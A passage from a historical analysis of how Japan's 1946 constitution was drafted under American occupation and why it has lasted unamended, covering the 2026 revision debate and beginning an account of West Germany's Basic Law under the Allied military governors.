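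When the Government Section's staff began translating the Japanese version, they found that it differed from theirs in many places. Kades and Matsumoto quarreled, and early in the afternoon Matsumoto left, saying he had to attend a meeting about the economy. Sato stayed, and from about 8:30 that evening until four the next afternoon, he and his staff went through the text with the Americans article by article. According to the National Diet Library's *Negotiations with GHQ and Drafting the Constitution of Japan (March 5 Draft)*, the cabinet received and reviewed each part as the negotiators finished it. By about five o'clock the ministers were on their way to the palace to show the emperor the draft.

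The cabinet published an outline on March 6, and MacArthur announced his "deep satisfaction" with a decision by Japan's emperor and government. The press reported nothing about the pressure behind the decision, according to *Scooping the General*, from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The National Diet Library says the public was surprised by how radical the text was but mostly received it well.

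The Far Eastern Commission was less pleased, and asked Washington to pass the commission's views to MacArthur quickly because the constitution might influence the coming election. *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs*, an Australian cable, shows that Australia's envoy had complained about MacArthur praising the draft without consulting the commission. Yet the commission's *Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution* called for an independent judiciary, elected local governments and equal rights, all of which the Americans had already put in the draft, so the commission's complaint was at least partly about who got to decide.

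Japan held a general election on April 10, the first in which women voted. The Allies had purged many prewar politicians, and Elkins and colleagues note that few candidates discussed the constitution, so the election was hardly a referendum on it. The Diet then debated the text through the summer. Tokujiro Kanamori, the minister in charge, explained it to the members and maintained the pretense that the Japanese had written it.

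The House of Representatives gave its final approval on October 7 by 342 votes to 5, according to Nuremberg Media's *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (2021). The 98.6 percent in favor was close to the official result of Haiti's plebiscite. Unlike Haiti's assembly, which had been closed for refusing a draft, the Diet had spent months debating and amending the text. The House of Peers also voted in favor, although the new constitution abolished that chamber. The emperor promulgated the constitution on November 3, 1946, as an amendment to the Meiji Constitution, and it took effect six months later.

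### Land and the second chamber

The American draft, *Constitution of Japan* (Kades, Hussey and colleagues, 1946), gave the state "the ultimate fee to the land and to all natural resources", where "fee" means ownership. Individuals could still hold property, and the state had to pay fair compensation for anything it took, so the clause would not have immediately nationalized private farms. But the Japanese ministers rejected it as communist, and the Americans conceded.

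Landowners gained from the deletion, though a separate land reform soon broke up many large estates. Nobody in the Government Section seems to have expected to profit from the clause, unlike the Americans in Haiti who hoped to buy land, and that may be why they agreed to remove it.

The draft also provided for a single elected chamber. At the February 13 meeting, Matsumoto objected that one party might win a majority and go to one extreme, and its rival might then win and go to the other. He said a second chamber would give policy some continuity. Whitney answered that the American Senate existed to represent the states, a need Japan did not have, and that with the peerage gone there was no need for a House of Peers. But he said MacArthur would consider two chambers as long as the draft's basic principles survived.

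Matsumoto's argument about stability won Japan a second chamber, the House of Councillors, but voters elect its members, so the nobles still lost their seats. Elkins and colleagues point out that the Japanese moved the draft closer to the American model on both land and the two chambers. The Government Section had to be persuaded to accept these changes, which suggests that it was not trying to copy the US Constitution.

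### The emperor

Japanese officials had much less room to bargain over the emperor. The American draft made him "the symbol of the State", with no governmental powers, and derived his position "from the sovereign will of the People, and from no other source". The final text, in *The Constitution of Japan* (2013), drops the last phrase and derives his position from "the will of the people with whom resides sovereign power". This wording is softer but gives him no more power than the draft did.

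MacArthur's note had put the emperor "at the head of the state", so the staff reduced the emperor's role further than they were told to. The US government wanted the Japanese either to abolish the throne or to make it more democratic, while the Japanese ministers wanted above all to save it. The draft kept the throne but removed the powers that the ministers' own circle had exercised in its name. The ministers had reason to accept this, since some Allied governments wanted to put the emperor on trial.

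### From persons to nationals

Japanese officials resisted most skillfully over who would have rights. The American draft declared "all natural persons" equal before the law, banned discrimination on grounds that included national origin, and gave foreigners equal protection in a separate article. In its policy paper, Washington had criticized the Meiji Constitution for protecting only Japanese subjects.

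According to Wetherall's comparison of the drafts, Sato and Matsumoto's version of early March limited the equality article to *kokumin* (nationals) and dropped national origin from the list of prohibited grounds for discrimination. It kept a separate article on foreigners. The Americans objected during the all-night session, and Sato's notes record a compromise. The equality article would cover all natural persons, Japanese or not, and forbid discrimination by nationality. In exchange, the separate article on foreigners would be removed.

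The next day's Japanese text had only "all persons", without the reference to nationality. In April officials rewrote the constitution in everyday Japanese, and "persons" in the equality article became "nationals" again. Sato noted that his side had made the change without American agreement. By then the separate protection for foreigners was also gone, so the compromise had left them less protected than Sato's first version would have.

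Kades noticed, partly because the Far Eastern Commission had been asking about the translation of these words. According to Sato's notes, he insisted that basic human rights applied to foreigners and had the Japanese and English compared line by line. If rights for foreigners did not fit a chapter headed "rights and duties of the people", he said, they could change the heading. The officials restored "persons" in ten articles, including those on religious freedom and arrest. But Kades accepted their wording in the equality article. He reasoned that it banned discrimination by race, not by nationality, and said he could not see why they needed the change. In July a House committee added Article 10, which leaves the definition of a Japanese national to ordinary law.

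Wetherall has some sympathy for the officials, who found "national origin" vague and were used to law based on nationality. He also argues that the Americans were asking for something their own constitution did not provide. That goes too far, because the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection to "any person" within a state's jurisdiction. Whatever their reasons, the officials narrowed the rights of people who were not represented in the talks. In practice, the constitution's basic rights generally extend to foreigners, but Japanese courts allow the state to limit them according to a person's legal status.

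### Women's equality

Beate Sirota drafted the articles on women's rights as a member of the civil rights committee, alongside Pieter Roest and Harry Wildes. She was 22 when she joined and had spent much of her childhood in Tokyo. The committee's version, in GHQ's *Original drafts of committee reports*, based marriage on "mutual consent instead of parental coercion" and "cooperation instead of male domination". It required the Diet to replace laws on inheritance, divorce and property that conflicted with the equality of the sexes. It also called for help for pregnant women and nursing mothers and "just rights" for children born outside marriage.

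The version that went to the Japanese kept the marriage article almost word for word but cut the provisions for mothers and for children born outside marriage. The final Article 24 has milder language but keeps free choice in marriage and equal rights for husband and wife.

In the article on equality of the sexes, American officials overrode the interests of Japanese men who controlled their families' property and their children's marriages. It is hard to find an American strategic interest behind the article. The US Constitution has no such article, and equality of the sexes was not among the reforms that Washington, in its paper, told MacArthur to seek. The idea had Japanese supporters, including the Constitution Investigation Association, which had asked for full equality in December 1945, but they had no place in the cabinet.

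### Where Article 9 came from

Article 9 renounces war and armed forces, and nobody has settled who thought of it. MacArthur wrote in his memoirs that Shidehara suggested a peace clause to him. Shidehara also claimed the idea, and the two men met on January 24, ten days before MacArthur wrote his note. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* adds a third candidate, the former diplomat Toshio Shiratori, whose letter to Shidehara had reached MacArthur's headquarters by January 20. But no one knows who delivered the letter or who read it.

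The two main witnesses agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence because both had reasons to prefer a Japanese author. MacArthur wanted the constitution to look Japanese, and Shidehara would rather have proposed a great ideal than taken an order. The plan that Shidehara's own cabinet submitted two weeks after the meeting still provided for armed forces. The cabinet had argued over that provision, so Shidehara may have wanted to drop it and lost. Elkins and colleagues cite research suggesting that Japanese drafters had already given up the emperor's command of the army, but that is a much smaller step than renouncing war.

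Most likely, Shidehara spoke to MacArthur about renouncing war in some form, and MacArthur chose to make it a binding clause. Although the idea may have been Japanese, the Americans decided to require it.

The clause then changed in two important ways. The Government Section dropped the words in MacArthur's note that ruled out war even for self-defense. In the summer, a House committee chaired by Hitoshi Ashida added the phrase "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of the second paragraph, which bans armed forces. The first paragraph renounces war as a way of settling international disputes. If that is the "aim", the second paragraph bans only forces meant for such wars and allows forces for self-defense. But the first paragraph also mentions sincerely seeking international peace, and if that is the aim, the ban could still be total. Ashida's reason for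 the change is unclear, but the new phrase gave later governments an argument for rearming.

### Imposition or collusion

Critics of the constitution have long said that the Americans imposed it. Elkins and colleagues, drawing heavily on Ray Moore and Donald Robinson, call the story "one of collusion more than imposition". They point to the changes the Japanese won, the strength of Japanese liberalism before the war and Japanese officials' help in getting the text adopted. In their view, Japan's elites could even have rejected the draft if they had united, although the Far Eastern Commission would then probably have imposed its own settlement.

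Whitney's conduct on February 13 is hard to describe as collusion, because he warned Japanese officials that refusing the draft might cost them their jobs and endanger their emperor. Rejecting it was not much of an alternative if it meant harsher terms from other foreigners. The Japanese got their way on land, the second chamber and the reach of the equality article, but Whitney had said from the start that the basic principles were fixed, and popular sovereignty, a powerless emperor and the renunciation of war all survived.

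The Americans imposed the constitution's main principles on the cabinet, and the two sides then colluded to mislead the Far Eastern Commission and the Japanese public about who had written it. MacArthur got a constitution before the commission could stop him, and the ministers got protection for the throne and American support for their own careers. The constitution was less of an imposition on Japanese liberals, since the Americans had borrowed from a draft by liberal scholars.

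The peers, the generals and the advisers around the throne lost powers that Matsumoto's outline would have reduced only slightly. Other local interests did better. Property owners got the land clause removed, and officials kept foreigners out of the equality article. Under the American draft, nobody could take a cabinet minister to court without the prime minister's consent, an immunity similar to that of the Czech deputies. The Americans had no prospect of becoming Japanese ministers, so a clause of this kind is not always evidence that its drafters were protecting themselves.

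They also left the method of election and the distribution of seats to ordinary law, so the politicians who would be running for office still made the choice that Elster thinks party interest affects most.

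## Japan since 1947: whom the constitution served and why it lasted

The constitution took effect on May 3, 1947, and by December 2026 nobody had amended it. Elkins and colleagues calculated in 2008 that it was about to set the record for the longest a national constitution had gone unamended. The earlier record was 61 years, in the United States between 1804 and 1865. Japanese conservatives have wanted to change the text for most of the time since 1947, and from 1950 the American government often wanted them to.

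### What the United States gained

The United States had fought Japan for nearly four years, and its clearest gain from the constitution was Japan's promise in Article 9 not to rearm. Australia, China and other countries that Japan had attacked gained at least as much from that promise. Japan gave up little by making it in 1946, since the occupation had already disbanded its army and navy. But a later government that wanted an army would have to change the constitution or find a way around it.

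In March 1948 MacArthur told George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, that American air power on Okinawa could protect Japan without bases on the main islands. Okinawans had no members in the Diet that passed the constitution. The United States governed Okinawa until 1972, so Okinawans did not have the constitution's rights for its first 25 years. Okinawa still has about 70 percent of the land that American forces use exclusively in Japan.

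The second gain was an occupation that needed fewer troops. Washington had asked MacArthur what evidence he had against the emperor. On January 25, 1946, he cabled General Dwight Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, that he had found nothing firm tying Hirohito to Japan's political decisions. He warned that putting the emperor on trial might make the country so hostile that the Allies would need at least a million troops for an indefinite number of years. The previous September he had announced that 200,000 would be enough within six months.

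MacArthur had already decided to protect the emperor, so he had a reason to choose a frightening number, and nobody could test it. But even if the figure was inflated, an emperor who told his people to cooperate probably did let the United States occupy Japan with many fewer soldiers, at a time when it was sending them home as fast as it could. The losers were the Allied governments and war victims who wanted the emperor tried, and the few Japanese who wanted a republic. One of these republicans was Iwasaburo Takano, a member of the Constitution Investigation Association, who had drafted his own republican constitution.

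### Women and workers

The articles on women, which security and the economy do not explain, went beyond American law partly because Beate Sirota, who wrote them, also had European models. According to Yang (2026), a report for Chinese state television, she searched Tokyo's surviving libraries and collected constitutions from France, the Soviet Union, Scandinavia, Weimar Germany and the United States.

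Letting Japanese women vote arguably served Washington's interests, but the family rights in Article 24, such as a daughter's right to inherit her father's house, did not make Americans any safer. In October 1945 MacArthur gave Prime Minister Shidehara a list of five reforms, with votes for women first and labor unions second. He hoped that women voters would restrain the militarists.

The labor clause, Article 28, is a harder case. It guarantees workers the right to organize, bargain and act collectively. The US Constitution has no such guarantee, and American workers relied on a 1935 law. Some occupation officials had worked on Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and believed in unions. They also thought unions would weaken the industrial conglomerates, which they believed had helped the militarists, so the clause had some security value too.

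MacArthur's support for unions had limits. He banned a general strike planned for February 1, 1947, three months before the constitution took effect. By July 1948, Washington wanted a prosperous anti-Communist ally, and that month MacArthur told the Japanese government to take away public employees' right to strike and limit their bargaining. The government did so by decree, only 14 months after Article 28 took effect. Public employees in Japan still have no right to strike.

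A clause that brings the outside power no obvious gain is therefore only weak evidence of good will, because the drafters may have given up nothing by writing it. When the labor clause later conflicted with the occupiers' interests, they overrode part of it while they still held power. Women's equality never conflicted with their interests, so there is no way to know what they would have done if it had.

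The constitution became inconvenient for Japanese conservatives. In 1954 a committee of the governing Liberal Party under Nobusuke Kishi, a future prime minister, proposed revising the article on the family. Women's groups campaigned against the change, and because women could vote, the politicians had to take notice and dropped it.

### Washington changes its mind

After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, most of the American combat troops in Japan left to fight there. On July 8 MacArthur authorized Yoshida, by then prime minister, to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. MacArthur had made disarmament a "must" in February 1946, but he now started rearmament without asking anyone to amend Article 9. The Americans trained and armed the reserve, and when it received tanks, officials called them "special vehicles". In 1954 it became the army of today's Self-Defense Forces.

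He could hardly have asked for an amendment, because it required a referendum that the government might well have lost after telling the Japanese for four years to renounce war. The government would also have had to admit that Article 9 banned what it was doing.

American officials soon wanted Japan to have more than a police reserve. John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the peace treaty, pressed Yoshida early in 1951 to build a large army. Yoshida refused, pointing to Japan's poverty, its neighbors' fears and the constitution. In talks in 1953 the Americans asked for more than 300,000 ground troops, and Yoshida's envoy, Hayato Ikeda, offered 180,000. That November Vice President Richard Nixon told an audience in Tokyo that the United States had made a mistake in disarming Japan in 1946, because it had misjudged the Soviet leaders.

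The United States kept its forces and bases in Japan through a security treaty rather than through the constitution. Japan signed it on September 8, 1951, the same day it signed the peace treaty. Japan could not give bases to any other country without American consent. If the Japanese government asked, American troops could help put down large riots stirred up by a foreign power. The United States did not explicitly promise to defend Japan in return.

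These terms look much like parts of the Platt Amendment. Unlike the amendment, they allowed intervention against rioters only if Tokyo requested it, and they never entered the constitution. In Japan, as in Cuba, the foreign power put the military rights it most wanted to keep into a treaty.

Article 9, which Americans had written, was meanwhile becoming useful to the Japanese government. The conservatives who followed Yoshida wanted to spend on growth and leave defense mostly to the Americans, and the article gave them their best excuse for doing so. A prime minister could cite it to turn down an ally's request without admitting that he disliked the request. Japan sent no soldiers to Vietnam, while South Korea sent more than 300,000 during the war. In the Gulf War of 1991, Japan paid about $13 billion and kept its troops out of the fighting.

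### A third of the seats

Under Article 96, at least two-thirds of all the members of each house must propose an amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which conservatives founded in 1955, has governed for most of the time since and has always wanted to revise the constitution. Throughout the Cold War the Socialists and other opponents held more than a third of the seats.

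Elkins and colleagues explain the constitution's survival as a bargain. The left wanted Article 9 to stop militarism from coming back, while the right cared most about the emperor, who had kept his throne. The Socialists had no hope of abolishing the monarchy or changing the economic system, but they could protect Article 9 and share in some benefits of parliamentary politics. They were better off defending the whole text than reopening it and risking that clause. Within the LDP, Kishi and Ichiro Hatoyama led a group that wanted revision, while Yoshida, Ikeda and others saw no need for it.

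The electoral system also supported the bargain. The Americans had left it to ordinary law, which divided the country into districts that mostly elected three to five members each. Each voter had one vote, so a party with a quarter of the votes in a district could usually win a seat there. In 1956 Prime Minister Hatoyama tried to switch to single-member districts. This change required only an ordinary majority, and it would have helped the LDP win the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution. His bill failed in the upper house.

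A two-thirds rule explains why the LDP lost votes on amendment, or never held them, but not why a party with a safe majority obeyed the rule. Many governments in other countries have ignored such rules or thrown out the constitution that contained them. The argument therefore works only if the LDP expected to suffer politically for doing the same, and Elkins and colleagues trace that expectation to the events of 1960.

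Kishi, then prime minister, had sat in Japan's wartime cabinet and spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal, though the Allies never tried him. He had negotiated a new security treaty that dropped the clause on riots and committed the United States to defend Japan. The Socialists feared the treaty would draw Japan into American wars and staged a sit-in at the Diet. On the night of May 19 police carried them out, and the LDP approved the treaty without them. Huge protests followed, a student died in a clash with police, and President Eisenhower canceled his visit. The treaty came into force in June, and Kishi resigned.

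Elkins and colleagues read this as the public enforcing the constitution. In their account, citizens who would not have acted alone could all see the same violation, and they punished Kishi for it. The evidence is more mixed. Many protesters were angry about the treaty or about Kishi's past, and would have marched whatever the procedure. The treaty survived, and the LDP won 296 of the 467 seats in the lower house that November. But Ikeda, who took over from Kishi, put constitutional revision aside and promised to double people's incomes. The LDP evidently concluded that it had more to lose from fighting over revision than from leaving the text alone, which is the calculation that a self-enforcing constitution requires.

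Japan is still not a clear example of a constitution that lasts without outside help, because American troops never left. They did nothing to enforce Article 9, but their presence made it easier to keep, since Japan could do without a large army of its own. A disarmed Japan with no ally, facing the Soviet Union and China, might have repealed the clause in the 1950s.

### A short text and a flexible one

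The constitution may also have lasted because it is short. The English version has about 5,000 words, roughly a quarter of the average for national constitutions, and the political scientists Kenneth Mori McElwain and Christian Winkler argue that it has needed no amendments partly because it leaves so much to statute. In 2015, for example, the Diet lowered the voting age to 18 with an ordinary law, while the United States had to amend its constitution in 1971 to give 18-year-olds the vote everywhere.

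This explains well why Japan has not amended its constitution on routine matters, which make up many of the changes in other countries. But it does not explain why Article 9 remains unamended, since that article is specific and has constrained the government since 1950.

The better explanation for Article 9's survival is that governments reinterpreted it. Since 1954 they have held that the ban on "war potential" allows the minimum force needed for self-defense. In 1972 the government stated that Japan could defend itself but could not fight to defend an ally, which lawyers call collective self-defense. On July 1, 2014, the cabinet of Shinzo Abe, Kishi's grandson, decided that Japan could defend an ally if an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's own survival, there was no other suitable way to respond, and Japan used only the minimum force necessary. In 2015 the Diet passed laws to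 carry this out. Most of the country's constitutional scholars thought the laws unconstitutional, and large crowds protested, but the coalition had the ordinary majority it needed. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional.

Each reinterpretation of Article 9 made amending it less urgent, so the text lasted partly because it restricted less. This fits poorly with the theory of self-enforcement, in which a written text helps people agree on what counts as a violation. In 1960 the public could see a government vote through a treaty after police had removed the opposition, but in 2014 people had to judge whether a cabinet had stretched an interpretation that earlier cabinets had already stretched. Abe stayed in office for six more years. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya 2026) concludes that Japan should amend Article 9 to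 defend constitutionalism. Defenders of the clause can answer that it still limits the government, even after being stretched. The 2014 conditions still rule out much that an American president might ask for.

A third explanation for why the constitution lasted is public approval. In a 2022 survey, 76 percent of respondents said Japan had not waged war since 1945 because of Article 9 (The Japan Times, 2022). The constitution was also written in everyday Japanese instead of the archaic legal language of the Meiji Constitution. Elkins and colleagues think this helped, since people can defend rules only if they can read them.

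But public support for the constitution was never as solid as its long record without amendments suggests. Asia Society's *The Spirit of the Japanese Constitution* cites an earlier book by Sakaiya, who reviewed postwar polls and found that the Japanese were never uniformly or consistently against revision. Opinion also differs between the two paragraphs of Article 9. In a poll that Asia Business Daily reported in May 2025, 80 percent saw no need to change the first, which renounces war, while 47 percent wanted to revise the second, which bans armed forces, and 49 percent did not.

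The blocking third probably mattered most until the 1990s, and reinterpretation has mattered more since. The best evidence is from 2016 to 2019, when parties that favored some kind of revision held two-thirds of both houses but never proposed an amendment. They could not agree on one, and after 2014 the government could already do most of what it wanted without one. A referendum was also risky, because if voters rejected an amendment recognizing the Self-Defense Forces, the forces would be worse off than before.

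### The complaint that outsiders forced it on Japan

Conservatives have called the text an "imposed constitution" since the 1950s, and Elkins and colleagues note that their attacks grew stronger once the true story of the drafting came out. That history largely supports their claim. The Japanese people have also never voted on the constitution, so it lacks Rousseau's free vote. At an upper-house hearing on November 4, 2026, the LDP's Tsuneo Kitamura called it "extremely abnormal" that nobody had yet consulted the people on whether to revise it, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026).

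Defenders point out that the draft used Japanese scholars' ideas and that the Diet amended it. They also have a good argument in that Japan later had chances to change the constitution and did not. In October 1946 the Far Eastern Commission decided that the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect, and MacArthur told Yoshida that Japan was free to make changes. Yoshida's government let the review period end in 1949 without proposing any. After 1952 there was no occupier to object, but a government commission that studied revision for years from 1956 could not agree on what to recommend.

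Another reply is that a constitution's origin is a separate question from what it has done for people. A text with an undemocratic origin can still protect elections, free speech and equality for eighty years. At the November hearing, the opposition member Hiroyuki Konishi focused on the constitution's content, arguing that its basic principles are universal.

Decades without an amendment do not prove consent, because under a two-thirds rule a third of one chamber can preserve a text that most people would drop. The high threshold predates the occupation. The Meiji Constitution also required the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each house, and only the emperor could propose a change. The American draft added the referendum and ended the emperor's exclusive right to propose amendments.

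The complaint that foreigners wrote the constitution also has little to do with what the LDP now proposes, which would leave nearly all of their text in place. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the party would keep Article 9 as it stands and add an Article 9-2 that mentions the Self-Defense Forces.

### The forecast of 2008 and the attempt of 2026

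Elkins and colleagues thought the bargain had broken down by 2008. The Socialists had served briefly in government in the mid-1990s, done badly and collapsed. The LDP's revisionists had gained ground. The new opposition, the Democratic Party, included former LDP hawks and had its own ideas for revision. They therefore expected an amendment "in some form in the next few years", although they thought most of the 1946 text would survive.

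The forecast that Japan would revise its constitution was right about the balance of political forces but wrong about the outcome. The Democratic Party won the 2009 election and left the constitution alone. Shinzo Abe returned to power in 2012, set 2020 as his target for a revised constitution, and resigned that year without one. The forecast seems to have been wrong because it counted everyone who wanted some revision as being on the same side.

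In February 2026 the LDP, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, won two-thirds of the lower house on its own, as Sakaiya notes. That means at least 310 of the 465 seats. Most lower-house seats now come from single-member districts, which the Diet introduced in 1994, so the change Hatoyama failed to make eventually had the effect he wanted. The obstacle to amendment is the upper house. Jiji Press's *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026) reports that the LDP and its ally, the Japan Innovation Party, lack even a simple majority there. They hold at most 124 of the 248 seats and need 166 for two-thirds, so at least 42 members from other parties would have to vote with them.

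Takaichi told her party's convention in April that "the time has come" and that she wanted a proposal in sight by the next convention. Japan Today reports that the party has since moved the next convention forward to February 2027, which leaves her less time. In a message that September, she said that the constitution needed regular updating and that the LDP would pursue "debate for the sake of decision" in the Diet. The constitutional scholar Asaho Mizushima (2026) quotes the message in a critical essay on his website.

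The governing parties disagree on how to amend Article 9. The Japan Innovation Party wants to delete its second paragraph and write in a national defense force. At a lower-house hearing on November 19, the LDP's Yoshitaka Shindo promised that his party's amendment would not change the forces' constitutional status (Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, 2026). He said they would still use only the minimum force necessary and would have no weapons capable of destroying an enemy's territory. Nobuyuki Baba of the Innovation Party said at the same hearing that a purely defensive posture does not fit the alliance with the United States and that Japan should move to "active defense".

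Shindo's promise is meant to reassure voters, but it may also leave them wondering why an amendment is needed. The LDP's best answer is that an amendment would end the argument over whether the forces are legal. The Innovation Party could consider such an amendment worse than none, because the constitution would then recognize the forces while still banning "war potential". The present text stays in force when supporters of change prefer it to each other's versions.

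When the hearings continued on December 3, the LDP and others again called for naming the Self-Defense Forces or a defense force in the text, according to the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026). Kimie Hatano of the Communist Party replied that the problem was the LDP's record of building up the military in breach of Article 9. She argued that Japan should instead reconsider the alliance and the American bases, whose troops have repeatedly committed crimes. The strongest defenders of this American-written clause are thus left-wing critics of American power. Conservatives who want to remove American influence from the constitution also want closer military ties with Washington.

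Legislators are much keener than voters to add the Self-Defense Forces to Article 9. In a Kyodo News survey in February, 81.1 percent of respondents favored the addition. The Standard's *More than 80pc in Japan back enshrining Self Defense Forces in constitution* presents this as public opinion, but the respondents were almost certainly the newly elected members of the lower house, because Kyodo approached 465 people, exactly the number of seats in that chamber. In the survey of the public in Adnkronos' *TOKYO REPORT*, 42.2 percent wanted to amend Article 9, up six points from the previous survey, and 38.6 percent wanted to leave it unchanged.

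Voters' answers also depend on what the amendment would be for. Two-thirds of the supporters in the Adnkronos report wanted to make the right of self-defense clear. But Unseen Japan's *What Japan Thinks* reports that in April 2026, 64 percent opposed revising the constitution to send the forces to the Strait of Hormuz. In an Asahi Shimbun poll that month, 83 percent thought the constitution's pacifist foundation was already being shaken, according to Financial News' *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026).

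Opponents have also become more active. About 14,000 people rallied outside the Diet on November 3, the eightieth anniversary of the constitution's promulgation. Yang reports that citizens' groups used to put up one or two monuments to Article 9 a year but have put up 44 in the past two years. Takaichi has also lost some of the popularity that a referendum campaign would need. A Mainichi Shimbun poll of November 28 and 29 put her cabinet's approval at 41 percent and disapproval at a record 45 percent, according to Xinhua. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) had already reported on November 3 that the Yomiuri Shimbun, another national daily, judged that an early proposal was becoming harder.

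The amendment that has advanced furthest could extend legislators' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law after a major disaster or an armed attack. Newtalk reported on July 16 that the parties had an outline of the wording and that the LDP, the Innovation Party and the opposition Democratic Party for the People all wanted to speed up the amendment. In Jiji Press's *Debate Underway on Emergency Clause for Japan Constitution* (2026), the disaster specialist Yoshiaki Kawata argues that existing law is too slow when several ministries must coordinate while damage is still spreading. Critics fear that the clause would concentrate power in the cabinet.

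Kawata makes a reasonable case for faster decisions by the prime minister. It gives much less support to longer terms for legislators, since the constitution already lets the upper house meet in an emergency when the lower house has been dissolved. An election may be impossible after a great earthquake, so some rule on terms might still be sensible, but this one would extend the terms of the legislators drafting it. If it passes, it will be the first amendment to a constitution written by outsiders, and it could let Japanese politicians postpone their own elections.

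## West Germany in 1948 and 1949: German drafters under three military governors

German politicians wrote West Germany's constitution, unlike Japan's, which American officials drafted and Japanese officials tried to change. The German constitution needed approval from three generals, each the military governor of his country's zone: Lucius Clay for the United States, Brian Robertson for Britain and Pierre Koenig for France. The generals tried to change the constitution, arguing with the Germans mostly about taxes, but they got much less of what they wanted than MacArthur had in Japan. Elkins and colleagues leave West Germany out of their main dataset, but it is the clearest example of supervision without drafting.

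### Two sets of instructions

The Western Allies decided at a London conference in the first half of 1948 to set up a West German state without waiting for Soviet agreement. They found it harder to decide what sort of state it should be. According to a commentary printed with *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors*, a British Cabinet paper of March 1949, each power first drew up requirements from its own experience of federations. The three lists did not match, so the powers settled on a general formula and added whatever details all of them could accept.

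Those details went into a confidential paper, the London Conference on Germany's *Letter of Advice to Military Governors Regarding German Constitution*. It asked for a second chamber to represent the states, and for education, culture and local government to stay outside federal control. The federal government was to raise and spend money only for its own constitutional tasks. But the letter told the governors to judge the constitution as a whole. The Allies at first kept the letter from the Germans. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, explained in the British Cabinet's *Germany-Basic Law (Provisional Constitution)* (1949) that they had not wanted to appear to be imposing a form of constitution.

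On July 1, 1948, the military governors handed the Frankfurt Documents to the premiers of the eleven western states. An assembly was to meet by September 1 and write a democratic, federal constitution that protected the states, gave the central government adequate authority and guaranteed individual rights. If the governors approved the text, each state would hold a referendum, and two-thirds of the states had to vote yes. The governors also asked the premiers to review state boundaries and listed powers the Allies meant to keep, such as control of foreign policy. In Elster's terms, the upstream constraint was loose, but the downstream constraint was tighter than the Germans knew, because the governors would check the draft against a letter its drafters had not seen.

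The premiers met at Koblenz a week later and accepted the task, but according to German History in Documents and Images, they wanted a "parliamentary council" instead of a constituent assembly and a preliminary "basic law" instead of a constitution. They also wanted the Allies to set out Allied rights in an occupation statute. They feared that a proper constitution for the western zones would make the division of Germany permanent, and they opposed a referendum partly because a campaign would be risky while the Soviets were blockading Berlin. According to a telegram by Murphy (1948), Clay's political adviser, the governors saw no difficulty with the new title and referred the referendum objection to their governments.

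Dropping the referendum moved the final vote from the public to the state parliaments, where the premiers' own parties were strong. *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (Birke 1995), which draws on British files, reports that Robertson came to support the change because he thought opposition from Communists, the far right and Catholic bishops might hold the yes vote to 60 percent of those entitled to vote, a result Russian propaganda would exploit. Unlike Haiti's occupiers, who had held a vote they could not lose, the premiers and Robertson avoided one that could embarrass them.

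In August, experts from the states met at Herrenchiemsee, on an island in a Bavarian lake, and wrote a nearly complete draft in two weeks. The Parliamentary Council had that draft to work from when it opened in Bonn on September 1.

### Parties, premiers and officials

The state parliaments had chosen the Parliamentary Council's 65 voting delegates. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats had 27 each, and the liberal Free Democrats, with five, could help either party outvote the other. Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, became the council's president.

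The Social Democrats wanted a strong federal government because they hoped to run it and to nationalize heavy industry. The Christian Democrats included the Bavarian party, the CSU, which wanted to leave as much power as possible to the states. Adenauer treated federalism as a practical matter. British officials suspected that he was in no hurry, and one told Robertson in November that Adenauer was delaying the elections until his party had settled its quarrel with the Bavarians.

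The state premiers benefited from the design of the second chamber. On October 26 Walter Menzel, a leading Social Democrat, and Hans Ehard, Bavaria's premier, prepared a compromise under which delegates of the state governments, rather than elected senators, would sit in the Bundesrat. This would give every premier's cabinet votes on federal laws. The Allies had asked for a chamber representing the states and had no reason to object, so they allowed it.

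The Allies objected to the council's position on the civil service. They wanted any official elected to the federal parliament to resign his post first. Many council members were themselves officials, a category that in Germany includes professors. The council refused to include the rule, and the final text only allows an ordinary law to restrict officials' right to stand for election. Today an official who wins a seat goes on leave and can return to the service afterwards.

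The parties also fought over the electoral system, as Elster would expect. The Christian Democrats wanted majority voting because they thought it would help them win, and the Social Democrats opposed it for the same reason. Birke shows that Bevin made a similar calculation. Bevin favored majority voting in principle, as a British tradition that tends to produce stable governments. But he told the Cabinet in March 1949 that a Christian Democratic victory would give that party a free hand in appointing the first civil servants. He wanted a coalition of both large parties and thought proportional representation was the best way to get one. The council adopted a mainly proportional system, but Adenauer became chancellor that September in a coalition without the Social Democrats.

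Bevin had no political career to pursue in Germany, but he served in a Labour government whose sister party was competing for power there. An outside drafter with such a tie can write a local party's interests into the rules.

### Who would levy, collect and keep the taxes

In the United States, the federal government and the states each write the laws for their own taxes, collect the money and spend it. Germany had a different tradition, in which the central government made most of the important laws and the states carried them out.

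The Allies wanted a tax system close to the American one. Their confidential requirements, which finally reached the Germans in a memorandum of November 22, 1948, allowed the federation to tax for its own purposes. It could also set rates and general rules for other taxes that needed to be uniform, but the states would collect those taxes and keep the proceeds. According to R. A. A. Chaput de Saintonge, the British liaison officer in Bonn, the Allies reasoned that a state that depended on federal money would have to do what the federal government wanted.

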